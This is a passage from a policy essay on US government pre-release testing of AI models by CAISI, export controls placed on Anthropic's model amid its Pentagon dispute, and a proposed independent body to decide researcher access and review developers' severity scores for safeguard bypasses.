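Government evaluators at CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) that CAISI has fewer staff and less computing power than the companies. Its independence is also uncertain. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and that a new director was pushed out after four days. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

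Those concerns came from a wider dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. When the export controls followed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them. Anthropic's supporters had grounds to suspect revenge, but no proof. Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, and OpenAI also had to restrict its model, though it had no such dispute. The government could have addressed the suspicion by publishing its evidence.

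Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Days before the June order, Amodei argued that officials should act on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism.

An independent body is better suited to decisions that can wait a few weeks than to stopping an attack in progress. It could judge whether a researcher deserves access or whether a developer has scored a bypass fairly, and it would have no sales to lose from either answer. Bucknall and Trager's proposed review board could make the access decisions, and the draft severity scale needs someone to check developers' scores. Neither role would replace a company's view of its own traffic.

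Foreign researchers would probably gain the most. The June order put a Canadian on a temporary visa at an American university in the same category as a Russian intelligence officer. She couldn't avoid the restriction by proving who she was or what she was working on, because the licence requirement was on Anthropic and covered every foreign person.
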